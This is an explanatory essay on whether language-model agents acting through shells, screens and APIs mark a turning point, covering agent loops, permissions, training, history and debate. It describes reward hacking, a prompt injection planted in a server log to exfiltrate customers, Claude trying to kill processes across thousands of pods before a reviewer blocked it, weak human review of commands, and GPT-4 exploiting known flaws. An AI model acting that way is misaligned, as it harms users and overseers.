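# Whether AI that acts on software and networks is a turning point in capability

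## How a text generator comes to act on software and networks

In the 2020s, "AI agent" came to usually mean a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for its next choice. Models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude first reached the public as generative models, which produce text, images or other data resembling their training data. By late 2026, models from the same families were running commands, changing code, operating accounts and moving through computer networks.

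Some observers consider a model that acts a new stage of AI. Others see the old models with tools attached, or steady improvements that eventually became good enough to be useful. Much of the argument depends on what happens between the model and the machine, which is simpler than the results suggest.

### From the next word to a command

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could follow. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The capital of Germany is": the model should assign the highest probability to "Berlin", a much smaller one to "Bonn" and a smaller one still to "Paris". Software then picks a token in line with these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the single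 predictions:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

People disagree about whether "just a next word predictor" is a fair description of such a system. One could equally call it a number cruncher, and *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that the reasons for preferring "predicts the next word" to that are also reasons to describe the system at an even higher level. Whichever description is right, the system can act on a computer because some text is a command. The line `systemctl restart nginx` is a string of tokens like any other, and running it on many Linux machines restarts a web server.

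The developer of an agent gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model can then output an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is output in a set format that other software reads as an instruction. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call to one of Claude's tools contains the tool's name, the input and an identifier that later matches the result to the call. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic's *How tool use works* says. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out its tool calls, returns the results and sets its permissions.

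*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions and the user's request. The model responds with either a message or a tool call. If it responds with a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message without a tool call. Codex resends the whole conversation with each query, and the model's only information about earlier steps is in that text. Every model has a maximum text length, called the context window, which an agent that makes hundreds of calls can fill. When the text grows too long, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

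### A stopped web server

Suppose an administrator types: "The shop's website is down. Find out why the web server stopped and get it running again." The agent has one tool, `shell`, which runs a command on the server. The administrator has set the harness to run commands that only read, and to ask before running any that change something. The server is a live system, one in real use, where a change affects people who are not part of a test. The model's first output is a tool call:

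`{"id": "call_1", "name": "shell", "input": {"command": "systemctl status nginx"}}`

The whole repair could then run as follows.

| Turn | What the model writes | What the harness does | Text that goes back to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to show the server's status | Runs it | Failed at 09:14; unexpected "}" in `shop.conf`, line 12 |
| 2 | A call to print `shop.conf` | Runs it | The file; line 11 lacks its closing semicolon |
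| 3 | A call to add a semicolon to line 11 | Shows the command to the administrator, who approves; runs it | Exit code 0 (success) |
| 4 | A call to test the configuration | Runs it | Syntax is OK |
| 5 | A call to restart the server | Asks again; runs it | Exit code 0 |
| 6 | A call to request the home page | Runs it | Status 200, the page loads |
| 7 | A message explaining the fault and the repair | Shows the message and ends the loop | None |

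The file's name entered the prompt with the result of turn 1, not with the instruction, and its presence there made "print `shop.conf`" a likely continuation. An administrator with an ordinary chat window could have served as the harness for the same seven turns by copying each command out of the chat and pasting each result back in. People who see only the old models with tools attached are thinking of this kind of exchange. But unlike a model giving a single answer, a model in the loop has to respond to results that no one foresaw, go back when a repair fails, and recognise when the job is finished. The loop also removes the person who might have noticed a bad command while pasting.

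### Routes to the machine

The agent in the example worked through the command line, where a program sends text commands to the operating system and reads text back. It could also have used a programming interface, a fixed set of operations that one piece of software offers to another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls this the most legible route because each call names an operation and its arguments, so the service can identify the caller, check the arguments and record the request. The third route is the screen, where the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model answers with something like "click at 640, 380", and the harness moves the pointer there. These actions are also tool calls. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* describes a model that reads screenshots and generates tool calls from them.

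Screen agents and command-line agents repeat the same cycle of perceiving, acting and observing. According to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), they differ in the feedback they get. A screenshot contains more information, while an exit code shows clearly whether a command worked. Commands are also harder to undo than clicks.

With models of the GPT-4 generation, an agent's success could depend on the interface it used. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, tested agents that managed virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. When creating machines, the command-line agent succeeded every time, in 1.6 steps on average, while the agent clicking through the web portal took 46 steps and succeeded a third of the time. When looking up the state of existing machines, the web agent did better and never failed. The two agents ran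 on different models, so the comparison is rough.

Newer comparisons hold more fixed. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested screen agents and command-line agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same goals, starting states and automatic checks for both. The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. But the command-line agents had to use a ready-made set of commands rather than write their own code, and those commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. After the missing commands were added, the command-line score rose to 69.3%. Zhou and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because they used the checking program to identify the missing commands.

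On a related set of tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), screen agents again passed more often, but the command-line agent took 141 seconds per task, compared with 288 and 622 for two screen agents. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), one model did the same tasks through a screen and through a programming interface, and its two scores were within four points of each other. So for recent models, the choice of interface seems to affect speed and cost more than success, provided the interface offers the operations the task needs. If it lacks one, the agent's failure can be mistaken for a lack of ability.

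### Permissions

The model does not decide whether its tool calls are executed. The surrounding program may refuse a call because the tool has run too often lately or because the user has no right to it; *What can agents actually do?* gives both as ordinary cases. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write rules that deny a call, ask for approval or allow it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks the rules in that order and applies the first match, so a broad ban overrides a narrower permission. A sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine, limits what a command can reach once it runs. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

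People have also begun to let models approve agents' actions. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves or rejects most file edits, commands and network access. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions and blocks those that go beyond the request or seem to follow hostile text the agent has read. By late 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive sessions, but warned that it "does not guarantee safety".

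Without the right to edit and restart, the agent in the example would still find the missing semicolon but could only recommend the repair. Its effect on the shop would be quite different, even though its ability would be the same. Zhu and Cai make the general point that a model can reason well without having any authority to act, and that a weak model can hold broad credentials.

### Training for the loop

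A model first learns from text that includes many commands and manuals. Developers then train it further for the loop itself. One main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This method suits tasks whose results a program can check.

To train a model for the web-server repair, developers would build a virtual machine with a broken configuration and let the model make, for example, eight attempts. After each attempt, a script requests the home page and gives 1 point if it loads and 0 if it does not. If two attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. In a common form of the method, training then makes the tokens the model wrote in successful attempts more probable, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and those in failed attempts less probable, with a weight of 0.25. The script does not grade individual steps,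 but the model becomes more likely to read the error message before changing anything because attempts that start that way succeed more often. The script would also give a point to an attempt that deleted the shop and put up an empty page, because it checks only whether the page loads.

How much such training adds is hard to judge from outside. According to Anthropic, Claude has been through thousands of successful runs with the company's standard tools, and it calls them more reliably and recovers from errors better than it does with custom tools that do the same thing. Those runs could have been used for reinforcement learning or as examples to imitate. If Anthropic's account is right, "the same model with tools attached" is an incomplete description, because developers have also changed the model to suit the tools. But Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that the company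 trained Claude to use a screen on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access, and was surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. This suggests that the model already had most of the ability it needed. Both accounts come from the developer, and neither includes a comparison that would separate what the model could already do from what the training added.

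### From 2022 to late 2026

The first language models to use tools were research systems. OpenAI's WebGPT learned through imitation and reinforcement learning to search the web to answer questions. In October 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a suitable prompt could be enough. The researchers used Google's PaLM model without further training and put one to six worked examples in its prompt. For factual questions, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer. It alternated written "thoughts", which change nothing outside the text, with actions and their results.

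Yao and colleagues found that the method did better than reasoning alone at checking factual claims (60.9% correct against 56.3%) but slightly worse on questions that need several facts (27.4% against 29.4%). It beat systems trained specifically for the task by 34 percentage points in a text-based game and by 10 in a simulated online shop.

Toolformer, a 2023 model, learned when calling an outside program would help, and Reflexion let a model retry a task using written notes on its earlier failure. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) traces the development from these to SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports from public software projects, and to SWE-agent, which gave models commands designed for them rather than for people. Zhu and Cai collect the early scores, which were low. SWE-agent solved 12.5% of SWE-bench. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the web tasks in WebArena, compared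 with 78.24% for people. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld, no system reached 12.2%, while people scored 72.4%.

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a screen, mouse and keyboard, as a public test for developers. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described the feature as experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". The model scored 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots alone, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system, and 22.0% when it had more steps. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that it felt "like delegating a task rather than managing one", a remark Axios quoted in *Bots venture beyond the text box*. In its research post, Anthropic called computer use "a significant breakthrough in AI progress", but a few paragraphs later described it as mainly a way to lower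 the barrier to using skills the model already had, rather than a fundamental increase in those skills.

OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. Bakal reports that by 2026, coding agents were increasingly visible as contributors to public software projects. The August 2026 version of Anthropic's tools for operating a screen no longer requires a beta marker in requests, and Anthropic notes that Claude typically uses these tools alongside a shell and a text editor. In the same month, the company previewed a common driver layer that could let agents find and operate programmable hardware.

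Over these four years, the loop has stayed much as Yao and colleagues described it, but nearly everything around it has changed. Zhu and Cai complain that people use "more agentic" for at least four changes that can occur independently: a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task, and access to a higher-stakes environment.

### What "turning point" could mean

"Turning point" is just as loose. It has at least three senses in this debate, and they predict different things.

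An ability is **different in kind** if older abilities neither contain nor predict it. If acting is such an ability, a model's results on text (exam questions, mathematics, summaries) should be a poor guide to how well it acts. Two models with equal text scores would often differ widely at repairing servers, and a statistical analysis of many models on many tests would need a separate dimension for acting. In its remark about existing skills, Anthropic in effect denies that acting is different in kind, even if the word "breakthrough" suggests otherwise.

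A **change of pace** means that measured progress becomes faster than its earlier trend. If acting on software and networks brought such a change, the trend line should bend at about the time models began to act. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon H doubles every d months, then H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d), which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale however small d is. Growth can therefore be fast without a change of pace, which requires d to shrink.

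In a **threshold in use**, capability grows smoothly, without a separate ability or a bend in the trend, but past some level its practical effect rises abruptly. Test scores should then look unremarkable while people quickly start to delegate more, for instance going from approving each command to leaving an agent alone for an afternoon. The evidence for this has to come from what people do, and it is easy to misread. Mollick made his remark about delegating when the model failed more than three-quarters of OSWorld even with extra steps. Anthropic's switch to auto mode looks like better evidence because it concerns actual permissions, but it also reflects a new safeguard (the reviewing model) and the company's wish to make its product convenient.

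More than one of these could be true, and evidence against one may not count against another. For example, a straight trend line would count against a change of pace, but it is what one would expect from a threshold in use.

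## The view that acting makes a new kind of system

People who think that acting makes AI a new kind of system disagree about what is new. Mustafa Suleyman described a new wave of products, David Silver and Richard Sutton a new source of training data, Zhenfeng Cao a new kind of software, and Gordon Goldstein a new level of danger. Their cases rest on four arguments, some of which could be wrong even if others are right.

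### A third wave

Suleyman, who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind and was then running the start-up Inflection, told MIT Technology Review in September 2023 that AI comes in three waves. In the first, classification, computers learned to label images, sound and language. In the second, generation, they produce new data of the same kinds. In the third, interaction, people would state a goal in conversation and the AI would pursue it with whatever tools it had, including by talking to other people and other AIs. The Independent's *ChatGPT AI is about to be eclipsed by 'interactive AI'* quotes him calling this "a step change in the history of our species". He said technology had been "static" and would now have "the potential freedom, if you give it, to take actions".

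Suleyman makes a significant concession when he says "if you give it", since this makes the freedom to act depend on permission. He also had a commercial interest in the idea. In a passage that Genetic Literacy Project (2023) reprints, he said of Inflection's chatbot, "This is what we're going to do with Pi."

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman distinguished what an AI can "say or generate" from what it can achieve in the world. To test the second, he proposed giving a system $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. According to The Decoder, he expected AI to be creating and selling products on its own within two years.

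The general direction of the forecast was right. Software that takes a goal and uses tools is now an ordinary product. Microsoft, where Suleyman now heads AI, announced features named Autopilot and Code for its Copilot assistant in November 2026 (Spataro, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, 2026). Agents have been slower to spread in commerce. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and found that software engineering accounted for almost half of them and e-commerce for a few per cent at most. Suleyman also backed away from an earlier claim about white-collar jobs in June 2026, saying he expected AI to automate mundane tasks over the next 18 months rather than take over the jobs (Okemwa, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, 2026).

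Suleyman's waves sort products by what they deliver, so even a perfect forecast would not show a difference in kind between the systems. A model that writes a shell command is still generating text, and the third wave begins when something runs the command.

By April 2026 others were announcing the change rather than predicting it. The occasion was Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, gave these reasons:

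- The model can link several flaws into one attack with less human help than earlier models needed.
- Power plants and water systems run on old software that is hard to patch.
- Attackers, who need to succeed only once, gain more than defenders.
- Security help will be scarce and will reach American interests first.
- Rivals will probably copy the capability within months.
- AI companies' control over their own models is weakening.

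The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had warned of a threshold at which AI finds large numbers of unknown flaws. Goldstein concluded that "it appears we have now crossed it."

Much of this list describes conditions outside the model. With old software and scarce defenders, even a modest gain in skill could greatly increase harm, so Goldstein's case is mainly for a threshold in use. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, went further in *Transformative AI has arrived. It demands urgent global action* (The Boston Globe, 2026). He called the debate "settled" and argued that whatever Mythos cannot do, its successors will. That may well be true, but his argument relies on continuing progress and gives no reason to think that progress changed course.

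### New data or new software

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that acting makes a new kind of system by changing how it learns. Silver led the work on the game-playing program AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They describe an era of simulation, which produced programs that mastered games with a clear score but did not progress to open-ended problems. An era of human data followed, producing language models that are far broader but lost the earlier programs' ability to discover things for themselves. In their view, agents that act would combine this breadth with the ability to discover. Such agents would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, act through screens and code, be rewarded for measured results, and reason in ways that people did not teach them.

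In April 2025 the two thought this transition "imminent" and pointed to the first agents that could operate a screen. In their account, acting matters because it produces data. Suleyman's claim is different. The agent that repaired the web server in the earlier example fits his description because it took a goal and used tools, but it doesn't fit theirs because it learned nothing lasting from the job.

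Cao (2026), in *Agentic Software*, places the novelty in the program. A traditional system, on Cao's definition, is S = (C, D, E), where C is the computing resources, D the decision rules in the source code, and E the environment that executes them. People write D before the system meets any input. An agent consists of a model M, a set of tools, a memory R and a way of planning, and it runs by repeating two steps:

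aₜ ← M(sₜ, R),  sₜ₊₁ ← exec(aₜ)

The model picks an action based on the current state and its memory, and executing the action produces the next state. No one has written the rules for choosing the action. A traditional watchdog script for a web server might contain the rule "if the server stops, restart it". If a semicolon is missing from the configuration, the restart fails and the script has no further rule. An agent facing the same failure decides to open the configuration file only after it has read the error. Cao calls this a "fundamental restructuring of what software is, not an incremental tool improvement".

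Cao also argues from complexity. A system of n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may or may not interact, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of interaction. Ten components allow about 35 trillion patterns, and an eleventh multiplies that by 1,024. Cao concludes that because human capacity stays fixed while the capacity of models grows with computing power, agents should eventually handle problems that no engineer could.

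This part of the case is weaker. Cao grants that real systems realise only some of the patterns, and engineers have long divided systems into parts so that they can build ones no single person understands. If models' capacity grows, a model that only writes programs for people to run also benefits, and only the point about decisions made at runtime is specific to agents.

Cao's own evidence shows the problems such decisions cause. On EvoClaw, a benchmark for long-running software work, twelve leading models of early 2026 scored above 80% on isolated programming tasks but at most 38% when they had to keep changing the same software. Errors from one step stayed in the code, and later steps built on them. Cao accepts that agents currently mainly augment people's work.

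### An output becomes a change in the world

An AI that acts on a shop's server may mistakenly delete the order database or send a customer an email that cannot be taken back, whereas a wrong answer in a chat leaves the server unchanged and can be ignored by the reader.

About 0.8% of the 998,481 tool calls in Anthropic's sample, or roughly 8,000, looked irreversible. Agents with at least one safeguard made 80% of all calls, and a person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%. These figures are rough, because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic often could not tell a real action from a simulated one. Counting by call also makes the risk look small. If an agent makes 199 harmless edits and then sends a customer the wrong email, only 0.5% of its calls are irreversible.

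Whether anyone can undo an action depends mostly on what the model is connected to. The same command to delete a database is a nuisance if the administrator made a copy an hour ago and a disaster if there is no copy. The harness matters as much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session inside the company in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. A reviewing model blocked the commands. Irreversibility is therefore a new feature of the whole system, but poor evidence that the model has a new ability.

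### Feedback supplies facts and corrections

A chatbot can list the common reasons why a web server stops, but it cannot identify a missing semicolon on line 11 of one shop's configuration, because no training text contains that fact. An agent can find the error by opening the file, and if its repair fails, the next test shows the failure. Silver and Sutton write that without such contact with its environment, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The essayist Gwern adds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that choosing one's own data is more efficient. Experimenters who check results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a fixed design would need.

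Much of what agents learn this way does not last. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) found that many agents at the time did not learn from their environment and relied on their general training instead. An agent repairing a missing semicolon has the error in its prompt, but that information is gone by the next session unless the harness saves a note. Some systems now keep notes. Cao describes Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that stores a procedure after a complex task and patches it if it later proves inadequate. Silver and Sutton count adaptation within the prompt as learning from experience, which makes the new era they describe easier to reach than if the learning had to last.

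An agent can also learn what its action did without learning whether the action was right. *Echo* (2026) points out that agents in open-ended settings have no "automatic oracle" to judge whether an action served its purpose. In the repair, a status of 200 showed that the home page loaded, but customers might still have been unable to pay. Feedback lets an agent correct the errors its environment reports, but someone has to notice the others.

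### Consequences can teach more than examples

A model that learns from human examples learns what people already do. Silver and Sutton argue that human raters impose a similar limit, because a model cannot discover a better strategy if the raters don't recognize that it is better. Training on measured results removes that limit. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

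These results are solid, but neither program needed a live system. AlphaProof acted on a proof checker and AlphaZero on a game board. AlphaProof's output is a proof, which is text, so a model can learn from the consequences of its actions in training and afterwards only write text. If this method removes a limit on progress, the result would be a change in the pace of progress, which should also appear in the trend for text-only work. Silver and Sutton assert that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing" by 2025, but they give no figures.

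Work outside games and proofs seldom has a reliable checker. Silver and Sutton reply that the world has many usable signals, such as sales, error rates and exam results, and that users' reactions could adjust which signals count. If an agent earned its reward with an empty page, as in the earlier training example, the owner's complaint would change the reward, but only after the mistake, which is acceptable on a practice machine and harmful on the real one. They admit that their proposal guarantees nothing. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes a way to train language agents on their own interactions without explicit rewards, and with less data. But an interaction without a score only shows a model what its action did, so the judgement that one result is better than another still has to come from another source.

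### Text that the system reads can steer it

Suppose a visitor to the shop's website has planted an instruction in the server's log to send the customer list to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that a model should treat as data. A chatbot that is misled by it produces a strange summary of the log, whereas an agent with network access might send the list.

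Older software has a version of this problem. If a website passes what visitors type straight to its database, an attacker can type a database command and the database will run it. But the attacker must get the syntax exactly right, and programmers know how to keep the data apart from the commands. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens, so an attack written in ordinary prose can work.

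In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm in 2026, the success rate of attacks that steer a system through text ranged from zero to about a fifth, depending on the model and its safeguards. Such steering therefore looks like a weakness that developers can reduce, not a fixed property of systems that act. It does require both an open channel for reading and permission to act, and a plain text generator has only the channel for reading.

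### The person at the keyboard

One objection to all of this is that an administrator with an ordinary chatbot can do the harness's job by copying and pasting. The same commands have the same effects on the server, including deleting a database. The administrator can also paste in the fact about the semicolon. A model that learned from consequences keeps what it learned even after its tools are removed. And an administrator who pastes in the log with the planted line may well paste the model's harmful command into the server. If a person with a chatbot can reproduce every effect, the agent seems to add only the ability to work without that person.

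The charity analyst Holden Karnofsky stated the underlying idea in general terms in the early 2010s, in a passage that Gwern quotes. A program uses its data to calculate which action would score best on some measure. It is a tool if it then displays the answer, and an agent if it carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one. It would not need to be better at scoring routes to drive the car. Karnofsky thought that programmers could swap one last step for the other in nearly all software, and he expected very capable AI to work as a tool by default.

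His scheme fits a single decision better than a long task. In the repair, the result of each action became data for the next calculation, so a program that displayed one answer and stopped would never have reached the semicolon. This loop adds something, but the administrator and the chatbot also form a loop, though a slower one, and people could work that way with the first chatbots. Gwern argues more abstractly that an agent can always choose to do nothing but talk, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. This assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and even then, being at least as good as a tool would not make it different in kind.

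The objection therefore seems right about the model's ability, since the model can work out the same things whether a harness runs its commands or a patient person types them. But it holds for the model's effects only up to the number of commands someone is willing to type.

### Speed, scale and the lost point of review

Gwern's main reply uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a trader causes half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed.

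The repair took six commands. If the model takes 5 seconds for each and the administrator takes 25 seconds to read, copy, run and paste, the pair needs 180 seconds, while an agent working alone needs 30. If the model were ten times faster, the pair would still need 153 seconds, while the agent would need 3. The faster model would cut the repair time by 15% with the administrator involved and by 90% without, making the agent 51 times as fast as the pair.

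The same applies to scale, since one person can type in only a few conversations at once, while an operator can start as many agents as the budget allows. Goldstein's case depends on this difference. He repeats Anthropic's account of engineers without security training who asked Mythos for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning. With a chatbot, they would have had to stay up and paste its output by hand. He also quotes the investor Lucas Nelson, who says the discovery of flaws is accelerating while "remediation still moves at human speed". That gap may narrow as defenders also use agents to make repairs.

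The loss of review is harder to assess, because it depends on how good the review was. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one such request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Someone who has to copy a command might also read it more carefully than the testers, who only had to click a button. People do look harder at larger decisions, and Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Still, a person at the keyboard seems to be a weaker safeguard than is assumed in the reply, and removing that person may reduce safety less than one would think if something else does the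 checking.

The case for a turning point holds up mainly as a threshold in how people use AI. Removing the person who types the model's commands gives the model no new ability, so the model itself is not different in kind, even if Cao is right that the whole arrangement is an unusual sort of program. The pace of improvement may still have changed, but the argument for that depends on how models are trained, not on who types the commands. Speed and scale jump when people stop supervising each step, and smooth improvement in models could bring people to that point. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and suggests this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. People can also stop supervising before the model is reliable enough to justify it. In the study of dangerous commands, testers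 blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% once they had answered fifty prompts.

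## The view that there is no turning point

People who see no turning point make two separate arguments. The continuity argument is that the models' abilities have not jumped, because a model still predicts text, the loop around it is simple, and each supposedly new feat has a weaker predecessor. The slow-use argument is that people take a long time to rely on a new technology, even though its abilities might jump. A surprising laboratory demonstration would weaken the continuity argument but hardly affect the slow-use argument, which would be weakened instead if millions of people suddenly handed their work to an unremarkable model.

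### Every feat has a weaker predecessor

The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* in response to the alarm that followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. He had met people who thought the ability to find and exploit security flaws had emerged in this model without warning, and he listed precedents. In 2024, researchers reported that GPT-4 could exploit known flaws. Mythos could also find unknown ones, but Anthropic had already credited its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 of those, and for Mythos the company only changed the number to "thousands". Newport concluded that the capability "has been around for multiple years" and that the real question was how much better Mythos is at it. He thought it was not much better, based on benchmark scores and on an experiment with small models that one of his readers disputed.

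The list of precedents is good evidence that the skill did not come from nowhere, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that progress has sped up. If models found 5 flaws one year, 10 the next and 10,000 the year after, every result would have a weaker predecessor even though the pace had plainly changed. Newport seems to see this, since he goes on to ask how large the improvement is.

His precedents are also all recent, and the GPT-4 in the 2024 study was already an agent with a browser and a command line. A progression from one agent to a stronger one shows that Mythos was not the first, but not that the ability to act developed gradually from the ability to write.

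### What GPT-4 did in 2024

Four academic researchers, Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta and Daniel Kang, carried out the GPT-4 study that Newport credits to IBM. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), they collected 15 flaws that were already public but that a careless owner might not have patched yet. Fourteen came from the standard public database of flaws. The fifteenth was a timing attack on databases, and thieves had used a form of it to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Eight of the 15 were rated high or critical in severity. The researchers rebuilt the vulnerable software in a sandbox so that no real users were at risk.

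The researchers wrote their agent in 91 lines of code. It used the ReAct loop of thoughts, actions and results, and had a browser, a command line, web search, a file editor and a way to run programs. They prompted it to be creative and not to give up. They gave each of ten models the public description of every flaw and five attempts at it, and checked by hand whether an attack had worked.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, the 87% that Newport quotes. This figure counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open models, exploited none. When the researchers withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one.

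This earlier result is a problem for the continuity argument. With the same harness and tasks, GPT-3.5 scored 0% and GPT-4 scored 87%, and Fang and colleagues thought this suggested an "emergent capability", meaning one that appears abruptly in larger models. They rightly added that this needed more investigation. The sample was only fifteen flaws, and an attempt that got most of the way to a working attack scored the same zero as one that made no progress. The weaker models also seemed much worse at using the tools, so their zeros may reflect trouble handling a browser more than a lack of security skill. The attacks averaged more than twenty actions, and one successful attack took 100, including 70 spent navigating a website.

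### A planner that used Unix

Older precedents make a better case because they involved no language model. In the early 1990s, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld at the University of Washington built a software robot called the Internet Softbot. It typed commands into a Unix shell, moved files, sent mail and queried the directories people then used to find things on the internet. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) explains how it worked using the example request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University).

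The user filled in a form, which the softbot translated into a logical formula requiring that Mitchell receive every memo that had the subject "budget" and did not contain the word "draft". To identify Mitchell, the softbot then ran `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, which lists the people of that name at the university, and asked the user to choose if there were several.

To send the memos by e-mail, the softbot also needed an address. Its library described what each available service required and what it would produce. `netfind`, a directory of addresses, required a person's name and either a city or an institution. If the softbot did not know the institution, it made finding it a new goal, and could search bibliographies for a technical report by that person. When a service was down, the softbot went back and tried another route.

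The softbot chose an action, had it carried out, read the result and chose again, as an agent does today. Etzioni and Weld contrasted it with ordinary programs, whose order of steps is "determined a priori by a programmer". Cao drew nearly the same contrast between traditional software and agents in 2026. Etzioni and Weld also thought that the softbot made for a "qualitatively different kind of human-computer interface". A program was already making decisions at runtime in 1994, so such decisions can hardly be what is new about language-model agents.

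The softbot could use only services for which someone had written a logical model by hand, and people also had to write the rules that guided its search. Users made requests through forms rather than in ordinary sentences, and the softbot could not guess from the context which Mitchell a user meant. Its designers also saw a danger that they had not yet dealt with. If told to bring disk use below 90%, the softbot might delete irreplaceable files, because that would satisfy the request as written.

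The commercial work that followed was much narrower. The University of Washington's *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on-line shopping* (1997) announced Jango, a shopping tool from Etzioni and Weld's company Netbot.

### Machines that attacked and repaired software

The other precedent is closer to Mythos. In 2013 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a contest called the Cyber Grand Challenge. More than 100 teams entered, and seven machines reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. They worked for more than eight hours without human help on previously unanalysed software in which the organisers had hidden flaws (DARPA, 2016). Each machine had to find and patch the flaws in its own copy within seconds and look for weaknesses in its opponents' systems. The machines relied on automated testing and formal analysis of program code, and none used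 a language model.

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. In a further DARPA announcement, Mike Walker, who ran the programme, called the event a "clear proof of principle" that defence at machine speed was possible. However, according to TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap*, Mayhem crashed and did nothing for most of the last part of the contest before it recovered.

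Mayhem then entered a tournament against some of the best human hackers. Walker warned that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking". It finished last, though it was at times ahead of some human teams. The organisers had to adopt the format of the machines' contest so that it could take part.

By 2016, programs could find flaws, write attacks and apply repairs without human help, but they could not work outside the testbed. Mayhem could not read a bug report, work out how a shop's website was built or look up an unfamiliar error message.

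### One system for any task

The usual reply is that the generality is new. One language model can attempt to patch a program or send a memo after reading a sentence, whereas Mayhem could do only the first and the softbot only the second. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies this argument to hacking. It calls the shift "qualitative" because automated attack tools used to need expertise, source code and days of computation, whereas agents can now start from one instruction in ordinary language.

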